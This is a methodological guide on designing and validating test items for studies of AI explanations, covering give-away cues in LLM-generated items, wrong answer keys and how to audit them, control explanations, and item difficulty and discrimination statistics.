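Teachers know from ordinary exams that the wording of a question can give away the answer. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls*, a guide for writers of medical exams, includes a question about the easiest way to keep up with medical information. The options are books, medical journals, guidelines, the internet and newspapers. Only "the internet" is singular, as the question requires, so a student can choose it on grammar alone. Writers tend to take more care over the right answer, so most grammatical slips end up in the wrong ones. That care can also make the right answer longer. According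 to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, both novice and experienced writers make this mistake because they want the right answer to be indisputable.

A language model can favour the right answer in the same way, and its prompt can cause other cues. The model may copy words from the prompt's examples into its items, and it may reuse a stock phrase whenever it has to alter a case or make a statement false.

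### Items that a classifier can solve from one half

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found both of these in inference items. Each item pairs a *premise*, which describes a photograph, with a *hypothesis*. The task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or may or may not be true. In SNLI, a widely used collection, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak gave the crowd workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which each wrote one hypothesis of each kind for about 44,500 premises. For "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4's contradiction was "Two women are swimming in a pool".

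Judged by the answer keys alone, GPT-4 did about as well as the crowd workers. In a sample of 300 items from each source, the researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's keys, 93% of the crowd workers', 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its keys.

They then trained classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, to predict the correct answer from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, nobody can know whether two women are swimming. A classifier should therefore do no better than the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer and is right about a third of the time. The full scores are in an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024).

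| Classifier trained on items by | Tested on crowd workers' items | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

All sixteen scores are well above a third. When the same writer produced the training and test items, accuracy was 86 to 96% on the models' items and 72% on the crowd workers'. A much simpler classifier that looked for only ten words that hint at the answer exceeded 60% on each model's items but barely beat the baseline on the crowd workers'.

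The next table gives some of the give-away words. The percentages are the share of a word's uses that fall under that key.

| Writer | Follows | May be true | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Humans (95%) | tall (85%) | Nobody (93%) |
| Llama 2 | outdoors (93%) | Someone (100%) | autographs (93%) |
| Mistral | There (99%) | may (98%) | bench (87%) |
| GPT-4 | outdoors (97%) | friends (94%) | swimming (92%) |

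GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times, mostly in contradictions, so about a third of its contradictions contain the word. The word is a sensible choice for a single item, because the photographs mostly show people doing something, and someone who is hiking, for example, cannot also be swimming in a pool. But GPT-4 wrote each set of hypotheses separately, so it could not avoid repeating words across sets. Other words probably came from the prompt. For example, Llama used "someone" only in hypotheses that may be true, and the prompt's example of that kind of hypothesis contains the word.

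The cues also carry over from one generator to another. A classifier trained only on Llama's items found the key for 81% of GPT-4's. Using several generators therefore protects less against cues than against errors in the keys. The classifier trained on the crowd workers' items did better on GPT-4's items than on the crowd workers' own. GPT-4's items seem to contain the same cues as people's, but more consistently. GPT-4 probably did not just copy the crowd workers' items, since its hypotheses share few words with theirs.

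The study used a single prompt and models from 2023, and no person took the test. Today's models may vary their wording more, but a researcher who generates variants with one prompt, one case at a time, recreates the conditions that produced the repeated swimming pools.

### Answers without the question

The options in a multiple-choice question can also give away the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer options from three well-known question sets but withheld the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the models did better than always choosing the most frequent answer. They did best on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style could reveal which answer was right.

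Those models had seen only a few examples. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options. On MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, it scored 23% with prompting alone and 41% after training.

To compare question sets with different numbers of options, suppose a classifier knows the answer to a share c of the items and guesses on the others, with chance g of being right. Then

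accuracy = c + (1 − c) × g, and so c = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g).

| Items | Chance (g) | Accuracy from part of the item | Share solved without guessing (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference items by GPT-4 | 33% | 96% | 94% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| Inference items by crowd workers | 33% | 72% | 58% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
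| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| Spanish specialist exams | 25% | 34% | 13% |

MMLU comes largely from real exams, and MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached 61% accuracy on a version of MMLU in which a language model wrote both the questions and the options. They suspect that model-written options make cues worse. This is likely, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

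The last row comes from *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026), which tested a classifier on 839 questions from the January 2026 exams for doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists. The classifier did no better than always picking the longest option. It used only 11 surface features, such as the length and position of an option, so it would have missed subtler cues.

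A model's high score from the options alone doesn't prove that the item writer was careless. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning models wrote when they saw the options without the question. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing a number because it looked the messiest. More often, the models recalled facts or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question behind a school science item, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

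*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts an item as having a shortcut only if leading models can solve it from the options alone but can't reconstruct the question. The second condition lowers the share of suspect items in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. The lower figure probably misses some cues, because a model that can reconstruct the question may still have picked the answer by its style. The model may also remember the question, since the same team estimates that 47% of TruthfulQA's items are online. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve current models could use the options to reconstruct about 25% of the questions in four medical benchmarks.

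The distinction matters less in a test of explanations, because if people can pick the correct answer without reading the case, the item can't show whether an explanation helped them judge the case. Many of these tests also offer the same answer options for every item, such as "AI" and "human" or "yes" and "no", so any cue must be in the case itself, as in the inference items.

### What a cue does to the explanation gain

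Suppose people are right 55% of the time without explanations and 70% of the time with them, a gain of 15 points. Now add a cue that lets everyone solve 40% of the items. Accuracy becomes

without explanations: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.73
with explanations: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82.

The cue reduces the gain from 15 points to 9, although the explanations help as much as before wherever people need them. The normalised gain stays at one third (0.15 / 0.45 without the cue and 0.09 / 0.27 with it), because the cue shrinks the gain and the room for improvement by the same factor. If only the shifted items contain the cue, the gain is six points lower on those items, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the explanations transfer badly.

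People with and without explanations may not use the cue equally, however. Let a be the accuracy people reach by reasoning alone, and r the share of people who use the cue where it is present. Then

accuracy = a + c × r × (1 − a).

With subscript 1 for people with explanations and 0 for people without them, the measured gain is

(a₁ − a₀) + c × [r₁ × (1 − a₁) − r₀ × (1 − a₀)].

The first part is the gain on clean items, and the second is the bias. The table uses c = 0.40 and a₀ = 0.55.

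| Who uses the cue | Accuracy by reasoning with explanations (a₁) | Measured gain | Gain on clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 9 points | 15 points |
| Only people with explanations | 55% | 18 points | 0 points |
| Only people with explanations | 70% | 27 points | 15 points |
| Only people without explanations | 70% | −3 points | 15 points |

In the second row, the explanation only directs people to the cue. It produces a larger gain than the useful explanation in the first row, but that gain disappears on clean items. The last row could occur if an explanation makes people concentrate on the details of the case and overlook the cue. Normalising the gain does not remove the cue's effect in these three rows. In the second, for example, the normalised gain is 40% on the cued items and zero on the clean ones.

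### Explanations that teach the cue

The second or third row could apply to the experiments in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020). Participants had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones written by crowd workers who had never stayed at the hotel. All the hotels were in Chicago, and an AI model had learned that the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake. Lai and colleagues suggest that people who make up a stay name the city because they don't know specific places.

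After a short tutorial based on the model, participants answered correctly about 60% of the time. When the ten most important words in each review also appeared in red for "fake" or green for "genuine", accuracy rose to about 70%. Highlighting the same words in a single neutral colour did not significantly improve accuracy, so people apparently needed to know which answer each word supported.

In a smaller study with 16 engineering students, 12 saw selected examples with highlighted words, and seven of those 12 relied on memorised words or patterns. One summed up the lesson as "Chicago is deceptive". This rule is useless for reviews of Boston hotels, but someone who had understood the suggested reason for it could look for "Boston" instead, or for missing details about the neighbourhood. The experiments can't distinguish memorising the rule from understanding the reason, because the test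 reviews came from the same Chicago collection as the training reviews. Reviews from another city would be a natural shifted set. A set in which real and fake reviews mention the city equally often would also be worth testing.

### When the writer changes with the subject

If people wrote the original items and a language model wrote the shifted ones, the two sets differ in who wrote them as well as in the intended way, and participants may notice. In *Can students identify AI?*, Vogt, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied 119 medical students at Saarland University in a family medicine exam that determined their course grade. Thirty questions came from ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and thirty came from Germany's national licensing exam. After each question or linked case, the students said which source they thought it came from.

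In the study by Vogt and colleagues, students correctly judged whether questions were AI-written or came from a licensing exam 63.9% of the time on average (95% interval 58.6 to 69.2%). Always answering "AI" would have given 54%, because 21 of the 39 questions and cases were AI-written. The students recognised both kinds about equally well, even though an expert panel had rejected some AI questions and edited others. However, they may have remembered the licensing questions rather than spotted the AI ones, since commercial study platforms offer old licensing questions for practice.

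Knowing who wrote an item reveals the correct answer only if the two go together. For instance, if the correct answer is "healthy" for every unedited patient record and "ill" for every record a model has edited, participants only have to spot the editing. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4 added if-clauses to reverse the answers. Those clauses would be just as revealing in a correctness test if each one really reversed the correct answer.

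An unnoticed change in who writes the questions can also distort the comparison. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (Säuberli and Clematide, 2024), six native German speakers answered questions about ten news texts, first without seeing the texts and then with them. The human-written questions were the hardest to guess without the text.

| Writer of the questions | Improvement from seeing the text (95% interval) |
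|---|---|
| People | 29 points (22 to 37) |
| GPT-4 | 26 points (19 to 33) |
| Llama 2 | 19 points (12 to 26) |

The intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. Much of the guessing relied on general knowledge, because many questions were about well-known events. The human writers more often asked what the text said about an event, which is hard to guess. The readers still gave GPT-4's questions the most top ratings, so asking people whether an item is good won't reveal that it is easy to guess.

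A third set of items, newly written by the model on the original subject, can separate the effect of the writer from that of the shift. Suppose the gain is 14 points on the human-written originals, 10 on the model's items on the original subject, and 9 on its shifted items. The change of writer then accounts for four of the five lost points, and the shift for one.

A cheaper remedy is to have one model rewrite both sets with the same prompt, so that they share its style. A classifier should then be unable to tell the two sets apart when the new items are variants on the original subject, though it will always be able to identify new-domain items by their subject. Rewriting also leaves a question's content unchanged, so the answer to a question about a famous event remains easy to guess. And it can't work in a test like HD-RL's, where people have to recognise AI writing, because it would remove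 the difference they are supposed to find.

### How to look for cues

A partial-input test removes the part of the item that determines the correct answer and checks whether a classifier can still predict that answer. In the screening items from the section on templates, the researcher would remove the three numbers and keep the story. A test for people often has too few items to train a classifier, but the prompt that generated them can produce a few thousand more for training. Training is worth the effort because prompting alone found far fewer cues in MMLU-Pro.

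People can take a partial-input test too, as the six German readers did. This costs more but measures the cues that people notice. In a study of explanations, another group could read the explanation without the case. If they do as well as people who get both, the explanations may just be giving away the answer.

Matched pairs of items make some cues useless by design. Balepur and colleagues recommended such pairs in 2024, modeled on the Winograd format, in which two nearly identical sentences have opposite answers. For example, a factory camera checks bottles from crates that fell off a forklift. In one item, 40% of the bottles are cracked, so an alarm is probably real. The other item is identical except that only 1% are cracked. In 10,000 tests there are then 90 real alarms and 198 false ones, so the correct answer is "false". A participant who ignores the percentage and thinks "forklift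 means real" would get only one of the two items right. Each participant should see only one item of a pair, because seeing both would reveal which number matters.

### The cost of removing guessable items

Researchers can also discard every item that is answered correctly in a partial-input test, but this may create a new cue. Suppose the longer of two options is correct in 70% of the items. If researchers remove all of those items, the shorter option is correct in every remaining item. It is safer to keep equal numbers of items in which the cue points to the correct answer and items in which it points to a wrong one.

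GoldenSwag shows how hard it is to filter cues out. Its developers selected it from HellaSwag to reduce several flaws, and its answers are harder to guess for models that are only prompted. But the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained found 93% of the answers from the options alone, compared with 87% for HellaSwag. The selection may have removed the cues that the prompted models used but left or even strengthened others. Items chosen because one predictor fails on them, like the templates in ALMANACS, may still be easy for another predictor.

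Removing items whose key a model can guess from partial input can also raise the share of items with a wrong key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 two-option items have a wrong key, and a model that sees only part of each item picks the true answer 80% of the time from general knowledge. It then agrees with the key on 760 of the 950 correctly keyed items and 10 of the 50 wrongly keyed ones. Removing these 770 leaves 190 correctly keyed items and 40 wrongly keyed ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 17%. The correctly keyed items that remain are also unusual, because an informed guess fails on them. If the model relies on style instead, filtering doesn't raise the share of wrong keys in this way, since the generator probably words its chosen answer just as carefully when that answer is false.

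Repairing an item keeps it in the test but carries risks. One question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine without seeing the question because the other options belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model no longer picked the correct answer from the options alone.

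Automatic repairs often go wrong. According to the language-model judges in Balepur and colleagues' *BenchMarker*, the share of questions in which a supposedly wrong option is correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one question about the change in an atomic number, the correct answer is "zero" and an added wrong option is "does not change". The team also asked three recent models to fix the writing errors in TruthfulQA, and between 56% and 68% of the rewritten items had a new error.

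### Cues that people may not use

A classifier trained on thousands of items can exploit patterns that no participant would notice in twenty. Some patterns, such as the swimming pools in GPT-4's inference items, are common enough that participants might notice them. Someone who judges 30 of these items sees about ten contradictions, and about three of those mention swimming. They may well spot the pattern if they learn the right answer after each item, but they probably won't otherwise.

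In real exams, obvious cues seem to have modest effects on people. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* compares students' scores on questions with and without particular flaws. Average scores were 66% when the longest option was correct and 62% on questions without this flaw, a difference that was only just significant. The difference was larger for verbal clues to the answer, with average scores of 71% on questions that had them and 63% on questions that didn't. Because the flawed and unflawed questions were not the same questions, some of these differences may come from their content. In *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*, option length was only weakly related to how well a question separated strong students from weak ones.

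In the Spanish exams, human candidates did better on the questions that the surface-feature classifier answered correctly. But those questions may just have been easier, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not test whether candidates used the cues. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same question, with a long correct answer for one group and a short one for the other. If both groups are equally accurate without explanations, that cue can stay in the test, provided the explanations don't draw attention to it.

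## Checking the answer keys and the content of generated items

An item with no give-away cues can still have the wrong answer key. For example, the factory camera in the section on templates looks for cracks in a batch where 0.5% of the bottles are cracked. A language model might write a variant that reads well, in which 5% are cracked, but leave the key at "false". In 10,000 tests there would now be 450 real alarms and 190 false ones, so the key should have changed to "real".

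### Five conditions for a valid item

Any exam question needs a correct answer key, only one defensible answer and a coherent case. A shifted item must also differ from its original only in the stated way, and the rule that the explanation teaches must be relevant to it.

| Condition | How a camera item could fail it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The key is right | The share of cracked bottles changes but the key does not | Recalculate the key, or have an expert answer without seeing it |
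| Only one answer is defensible | The text omits how often sound bottles set off the camera | Let experts answer "both" or "cannot tell" |
| The case is coherent | 40% of the bottles are cracked, yet inspectors found all of them intact | Have a reader list the facts and look for contradictions |
| Only the intended feature changed | The factory also buys a better camera | Have a reader who doesn't know the intended change list all the differences |
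| The explained rule bears on the item | The question is whether to replace the camera | Have someone try to answer from the case and the rule alone |

The dropped crates meet the last condition even though alarms there are probably real, because a reader who understood the rule could notice that cracks are no longer rare.

When language models change one part of a text, they seem to have particular trouble leaving the rest alone. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a model edited research papers to make their reasoning unsound. Human annotators found that 90.2% of the edits made the reasoning unsound and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal. Between 61% and 79% of the edits met all three requirements, depending on how much the failures overlapped.

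*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter routine. The editing model must change only the target feature, leaving even awkward phrasing as it is, and it may declare an edit infeasible. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite against the input text and the target. Claude Opus corrects a failed rewrite once, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. Allowing the model to decline is useful because some variants are impossible, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, and a model that must always return an edit will write them anyway. The two Claude models may well overlook the same problems, though, so people should still read a sample.

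### Where the key comes from

The sources in this table run from the most to the least independent of the explainer.

| Source of the key | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Program or formal rule | The rule or its inputs are wrong |
| Recorded outcome | The case doesn't contain enough to predict it, or the AI's advice influenced it |
| Experts who do not see the generated key | They make mistakes or disagree |
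| Panel of other models | They share the explainer's errors |
| The generator itself | Its errors go straight into the key |

A program that calculates answer keys can get them wrong if its inputs are wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) re-examined a test in which the answer is a clinical score calculated from a patient's record. A model auditor flagged 279 of the 1,047 keys (26.6%) as likely errors. Some came from values misread from the record and others from points added up wrongly. In some cases no score could be calculated from the record, and the key should have been "not available". Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they reviewed, but with so few cases the true rate of agreement could be as low as 65%. Templates avoid misread values because the key comes from the fixed numbers and not from the text.

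Recorded outcomes are independent only if the AI system did not influence them. If a judge detains a defendant on the system's advice, that defendant cannot reoffend, so the record will never show whether the advice was right.

Experts should answer each item before they see the generated key, and especially before they see a justification for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) had participants judge AI answers, half of which were wrong, in an experiment with 25 people per condition. Participants who saw the model's reasoning or a later justification accepted more of the answers, although they earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. Experts know more than these participants, but a fluent argument for a wrong key could sway them too.

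Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to use models to choose which items experts check. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) did this for 4,917 labels that give the meaning of a word in context. A panel of models ranked the items by how strongly its predictions disagreed with the label. Independent experts then decided the suspicious cases under a rule fixed in advance, and the panel's vote was never used as the label.

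### Estimating the share of wrong keys

A researcher with 1,000 generated items can estimate the share of wrong keys, e, from a random sample. Suppose an expert answers 150 of them blind, and after a review of all the disagreements six keys turn out to be wrong. The estimate is p = 6/150 = 4%. A suitable 95% interval for a small proportion is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

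with n = 150 and z = 1.96. It runs from 1.8% to 8.5%, so the full set probably contains between 18 and 85 wrong keys.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the gain the researcher hopes to measure, because the bias from shared errors can be as large as e. A sample of 600 items with the same error rate would narrow the interval to between 2.7% and 5.9%.

Reviewing disagreements matters because experts also make mistakes. Suppose an expert answers 2% of two-option items wrongly and 2.1% of the keys are wrong. The expert and the keys would then disagree on about 4% of the items, and the expert would be wrong in roughly half of those cases. A second expert can settle the disagreements by looking at both answers without knowing the source of each. This review will still miss errors that the first expert and the generator share.

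### Why a disputed key is not yet a wrong key

Checking every answer key with a model takes little work, and the share of keys it disputes can look alarming. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, October 2026) studied how bad advice leads a model to abandon correct answers, which requires questions with sound keys. Ni drew the questions from MMLU-Pro, cut them to four options, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 827 candidates. Sonnet judged whether each key was defensible and whether an accompanying justification, written by Claude Opus 5.5, acknowledged a flaw. After rechecking every item it had not accepted at first, it disputed 93 keys, or 11.2%.

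No human expert ruled on the 93 disputes, and very different error rates could have produced them. If 5% of the keys were wrong and the auditor caught 80% of those, about 33 disputes would be justified and 60 would be false alarms. If 10% were wrong and the auditor caught 95%, about 79 would be justified and 14 would be false alarms.

Ni's experiments used 300 questions on which another model, Qwen3.5-27B, had given the keyed answer in all seven trial runs, and 100 on which it had done so in only three to five. The auditor disputed 6% of the keys in the first group but 21% in the second. The second group may contain more wrong keys, since a capable model will often give a different answer when the key is wrong. The auditor may also have made more mistakes in that group, because questions that are hard for Qwen are probably hard for the auditor too.

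Ni repeated every analysis without the disputed questions, which was sensible because nobody has settled whether the audit's objections are correct. The main results kept their direction, but one estimate shrank from 16 points to 10 and was no longer statistically reliable.

Another audit, *From Small to Large*, had a model examine 612 medical exam questions and kept 125 flags after a second review, also by a model.

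| Model's verdict on the key | Flags |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 |
| Outdated | 3 |
| Another option is equally defensible | 37 |
| Question is ambiguous | 63 |

Only 18% of these flags were raised because the key seemed plainly wrong. Most concern the second condition, that an item have a single defensible answer, and replacing the key would not fix such an item. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the flags. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), people checked the original materials for every statistics question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. They confirmed that the key was wrong for two of 73 multiple-choice questions. The other questions they checked were hard, depended on an image, or referred to an earlier question that the models had not seen.

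Audits miss errors too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the answers of 114 models and flags an item if stronger models give the keyed answer less often than weaker ones. GPT-5.4 judged the key wrong or debatable for 81% of the 874 flagged items and 3% of the unflagged items. But there were many more unflagged items, so that 3% comes to about 550 items, compared with about 710 among the flagged. These figures also depend on a model's judgment. The method would also flag a correct key if the strongest models shared a misconception about the question. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its automatic signals with expert labels for 373 questions, nine of which the experts considered flawed. Each signal found between two and four of the nine.

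Experts therefore also need to check some unflagged items. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 items. Experts check 60 of those and find 30 wrong keys, then check 90 of the other 900 and find one. The estimated error rate is 0.10 × 30/60 + 0.90 × 1/90 = 6%. The one error found among the unflagged items implies about ten wrong keys in all 900, with a Wilson interval of 2 to 54.

### Valid items can still be easy

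In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of CondaQA and DROP, two sets of reading questions that people had carefully written. CondaQA's questions are about what follows from a negated statement in a Wikipedia passage, and DROP's require calculations with numbers from a passage. Both sets also contain edited versions, similar to the variants in a transfer test. One of the three researchers judged at least 100 generated examples of each kind against the guidelines.

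| Generated material | Valid |
|---|---|
| CondaQA: new question | 72.8% |
| CondaQA: negation expressed in other words | 96.5% |
| CondaQA: negation removed | 98.2% |
| CondaQA: negation applied to something else | 88.6% |
| DROP: new question | 88.7% |
| DROP: reasoning step added to a question | 65.0% |
| DROP: order of events changed | 86.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo did best at rewording or removing a negation and worst at adding a reasoning step, the kind of change a demanding transfer test needs. Acceptance rates also depended on who judged the edits. In a smaller sample, the researcher accepted 87% of the edits that changed what was negated and 53% of those that added a reasoning step, while 16 outside specialists in language processing accepted 65% and 78%. The specialists called the generated material valid more often than the human-written material in four of six categories, so they were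 not simply harsher on machine writing.

Small trials can overestimate how often a prompt produces valid questions. The final prompt for DROP questions produced 16 valid questions out of 16 in a small trial, but the larger check found that only 88.7% were valid. A result of 16 out of 16 is compatible with up to 17% invalid questions, even before accounting for Gill and colleagues having refined the prompt on such small samples.

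They then gave five language models the human-written items and those generated items that had passed the validity check. The table shows the averages over the five models.

| Measure | Human-written | Generated | Difference for single models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA, accuracy | 74.1 | 80.9 | +0.4 to +14.3 |
| CondaQA, all four versions of a passage right | 41.9 | 44.1 | −14.8 to +10.5 |
| DROP, overlap with the correct answer | 60.7 | 81.6 | +16.6 to +24.1 |
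| DROP, question and its edit both right | 34.4 | 53.2 | +2.0 to +28.0 |

The generated items were mostly easier than the human-written ones, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The CondaQA figures come from only about 60 generated questions, and Llama 3.3 did much worse on the generated sets of four passages than on the human-written sets. In DROP, the human-written sample seems to have been unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full human-written test, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues chose the sample because they needed questions that had human-written edits, not because the questions were hard.

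Still, valid items can be easy. The guidelines specify what a question must be about but not how much thought it must take, so a generator can satisfy them with the simplest question that qualifies. For example, one passage states that the star Sigma Octantis lies more than one degree from the south celestial pole and is barely visible on a clear night. The human writer asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night, which brings in both facts. GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about whether navigators would consider the star reliable under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. Anyone who knows that clouds hide stars can answer that question without the passage.

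The checks may even make the set of items easier. Specialists who check items against a guideline tend to prefer the plainer ones, and Gill and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step prompts that raised validity also made the items easier. They kept a generated question only if at least two of three paid annotators gave the same answer, which may have removed some hard questions along with the ambiguous ones. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744, far more than generating the questions.

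All these difficulty scores come from models. People answered 91.9% of the original CondaQA questions correctly, so even on the human-written set, explanations could raise accuracy by at most about eight points.

### Invalid items and the power to separate answerers

A test's validity doesn't guarantee its difficulty, or vice versa. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote 16,669 exam items in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind, and other models answered them. Automatic checks and a model judge removed about 11% of the items as invalid, for example because the question was ambiguous or the answer key was wrong.

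For the rest, Zheng and colleagues calculated each item's *discrimination*, the correlation between getting that item right and doing well on the others. A wrong answer key reverses the sign of this correlation. Suppose an item has two options, and strong answerers choose the true one 90% of the time while weak answerers choose it 60% of the time. With a wrong key, the strong group scores 30 points below the weak group instead of 30 points above it. The item looks hard, but its low scores come from the wrong key.

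Among the six main item-writing models, those with a higher share of invalid items tended to have lower average discrimination (r = −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many hard-looking tests are hard because they are flawed. This is plausible, but with only six models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in five. It also depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest invalid items (3.5%) and the highest discrimination. Among the other five models, the correlation is only −0.15. Since discrimination was calculated only for items that passed the checks, any real relation must come from flaws the checks missed or from general differences in how well the models write items.

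Their human audit illustrates how hard it is to agree on such flaws. Two raters examined 146 items, and at least one of them saw a fatal flaw in five, but both saw one in only one of those five. The raters agreed on 97.3% of all items, mostly because neither saw a fatal flaw in the other 141.

### Control explanations

An item can meet every condition so far and separate strong answerers from weak ones, yet explanations may still have no effect on how people answer it. Researchers can check for this with *control explanations*, which they write from the rule behind the answer keys so that they know which are good and which are bad. The good ones should raise people's accuracy and the bad ones should lower it. If neither changes accuracy in a study large enough to detect an effect, researchers cannot use the items to test explanations.

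For the camera, a good control would be "Compare how many cracked bottles set off the camera with how many intact ones do." It teaches the rule without giving the answer. If it gave the answer, a correct response would show only that people had read it. A bad control would be "The camera catches 90% of cracked bottles, so an alarm is 90% likely to be real," which many people already believe.

Researchers can calculate in advance the accuracy each control should produce. On the four screening items from the section on templates, someone who follows the good control gets all four right, while someone who follows the bad one always answers "real" and gets one right. But on a test with equal numbers of "real" and "false" keys, someone who follows the bad control scores 50%, the same as guessing. A bad control can lower accuracy only if it is wrong on more items than unaided people are.

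| Good control | Bad control | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Raises accuracy | Lowers it | The items respond to the content of explanations |
| Raises accuracy | No change | People see through the bad control, or already believe it |
| No change | Lowers accuracy | People already do well without help |
| No change | No change | The items cannot test explanations |
| Raises accuracy | Raises it | Both controls may point to a cue, or any text makes people more careful |

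Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify false answers, then used those justifications as examples of bad explanations to test their procedure. ALMANACS used true explanations as examples of good ones to test GPT-4 as a predictor.

A null result is hard to interpret without a good control. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use, with two language models in place of human readers. In one experiment, accuracy was 47.9% with the real explanation, 45.8% with an explanation taken from another case and 45.0% with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the explanations don't help. But the items may also have been ones that no explanation could help with. In a related experiment, the models had to judge which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into, and they were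 right 36% to 42% of the time, depending on the information they received. Always choosing the most common range would have been right 48% of the time. The explanations describe which inputs pushed the forecast up or down, and it is not clear that any explanation of this kind could reveal the size of the forecast's error.

The explanation from another case is a placebo, like the sham explanations in the first section. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), another study with models as judges, uses two placebos: generic text that fits any item, and real explanations shuffled between items. Unlike a good control, a placebo cannot show whether a better explanation would change the results on the items.

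Good controls also help find individual faulty items. If people get an item wrong more often with the good control than without it, the item's answer key is worth rechecking.

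## Piloting generated items on people and on language models

To see how a control explanation affects an item, researchers need people to answer the item with and without the explanation. They can do this in a pilot, a small trial run before the main study. Exam writers also pilot their questions, and they describe each one with two statistics.

### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's *difficulty* is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, so a high value means an easy item. *Discrimination* measures how well an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley (2025), in *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, calculate it by ranking test-takers by total score, then subtracting the share of the bottom 27% who answer the item correctly from the share of the top 27% who do.

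The calculation compares the highest-scoring 27% of test takers with the lowest-scoring 27%. If ten people take a 20-item test, each group has about three people.

| Item | Three best | Middle four | Three weakest | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 right | 2 right | 1 right | 0.60 | 1.00 − 0.33 = 0.67 |
| B | 3 right | 4 right | 2 right | 0.90 | 1.00 − 0.67 = 0.33 |
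| C | 1 right | 1 right | 2 right | 0.40 | 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 |

Item A works well. Item B is so easy that it hardly separates high scorers from low scorers. Low scorers do better than high scorers on item C, which is often a sign that the answer key is wrong. If C has two options and the other one is correct, fixing the key changes its difficulty to 0.60 and its discrimination to +0.33.

Many researchers instead calculate the correlation that Zheng and colleagues used in *BenchBench*:

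r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)).

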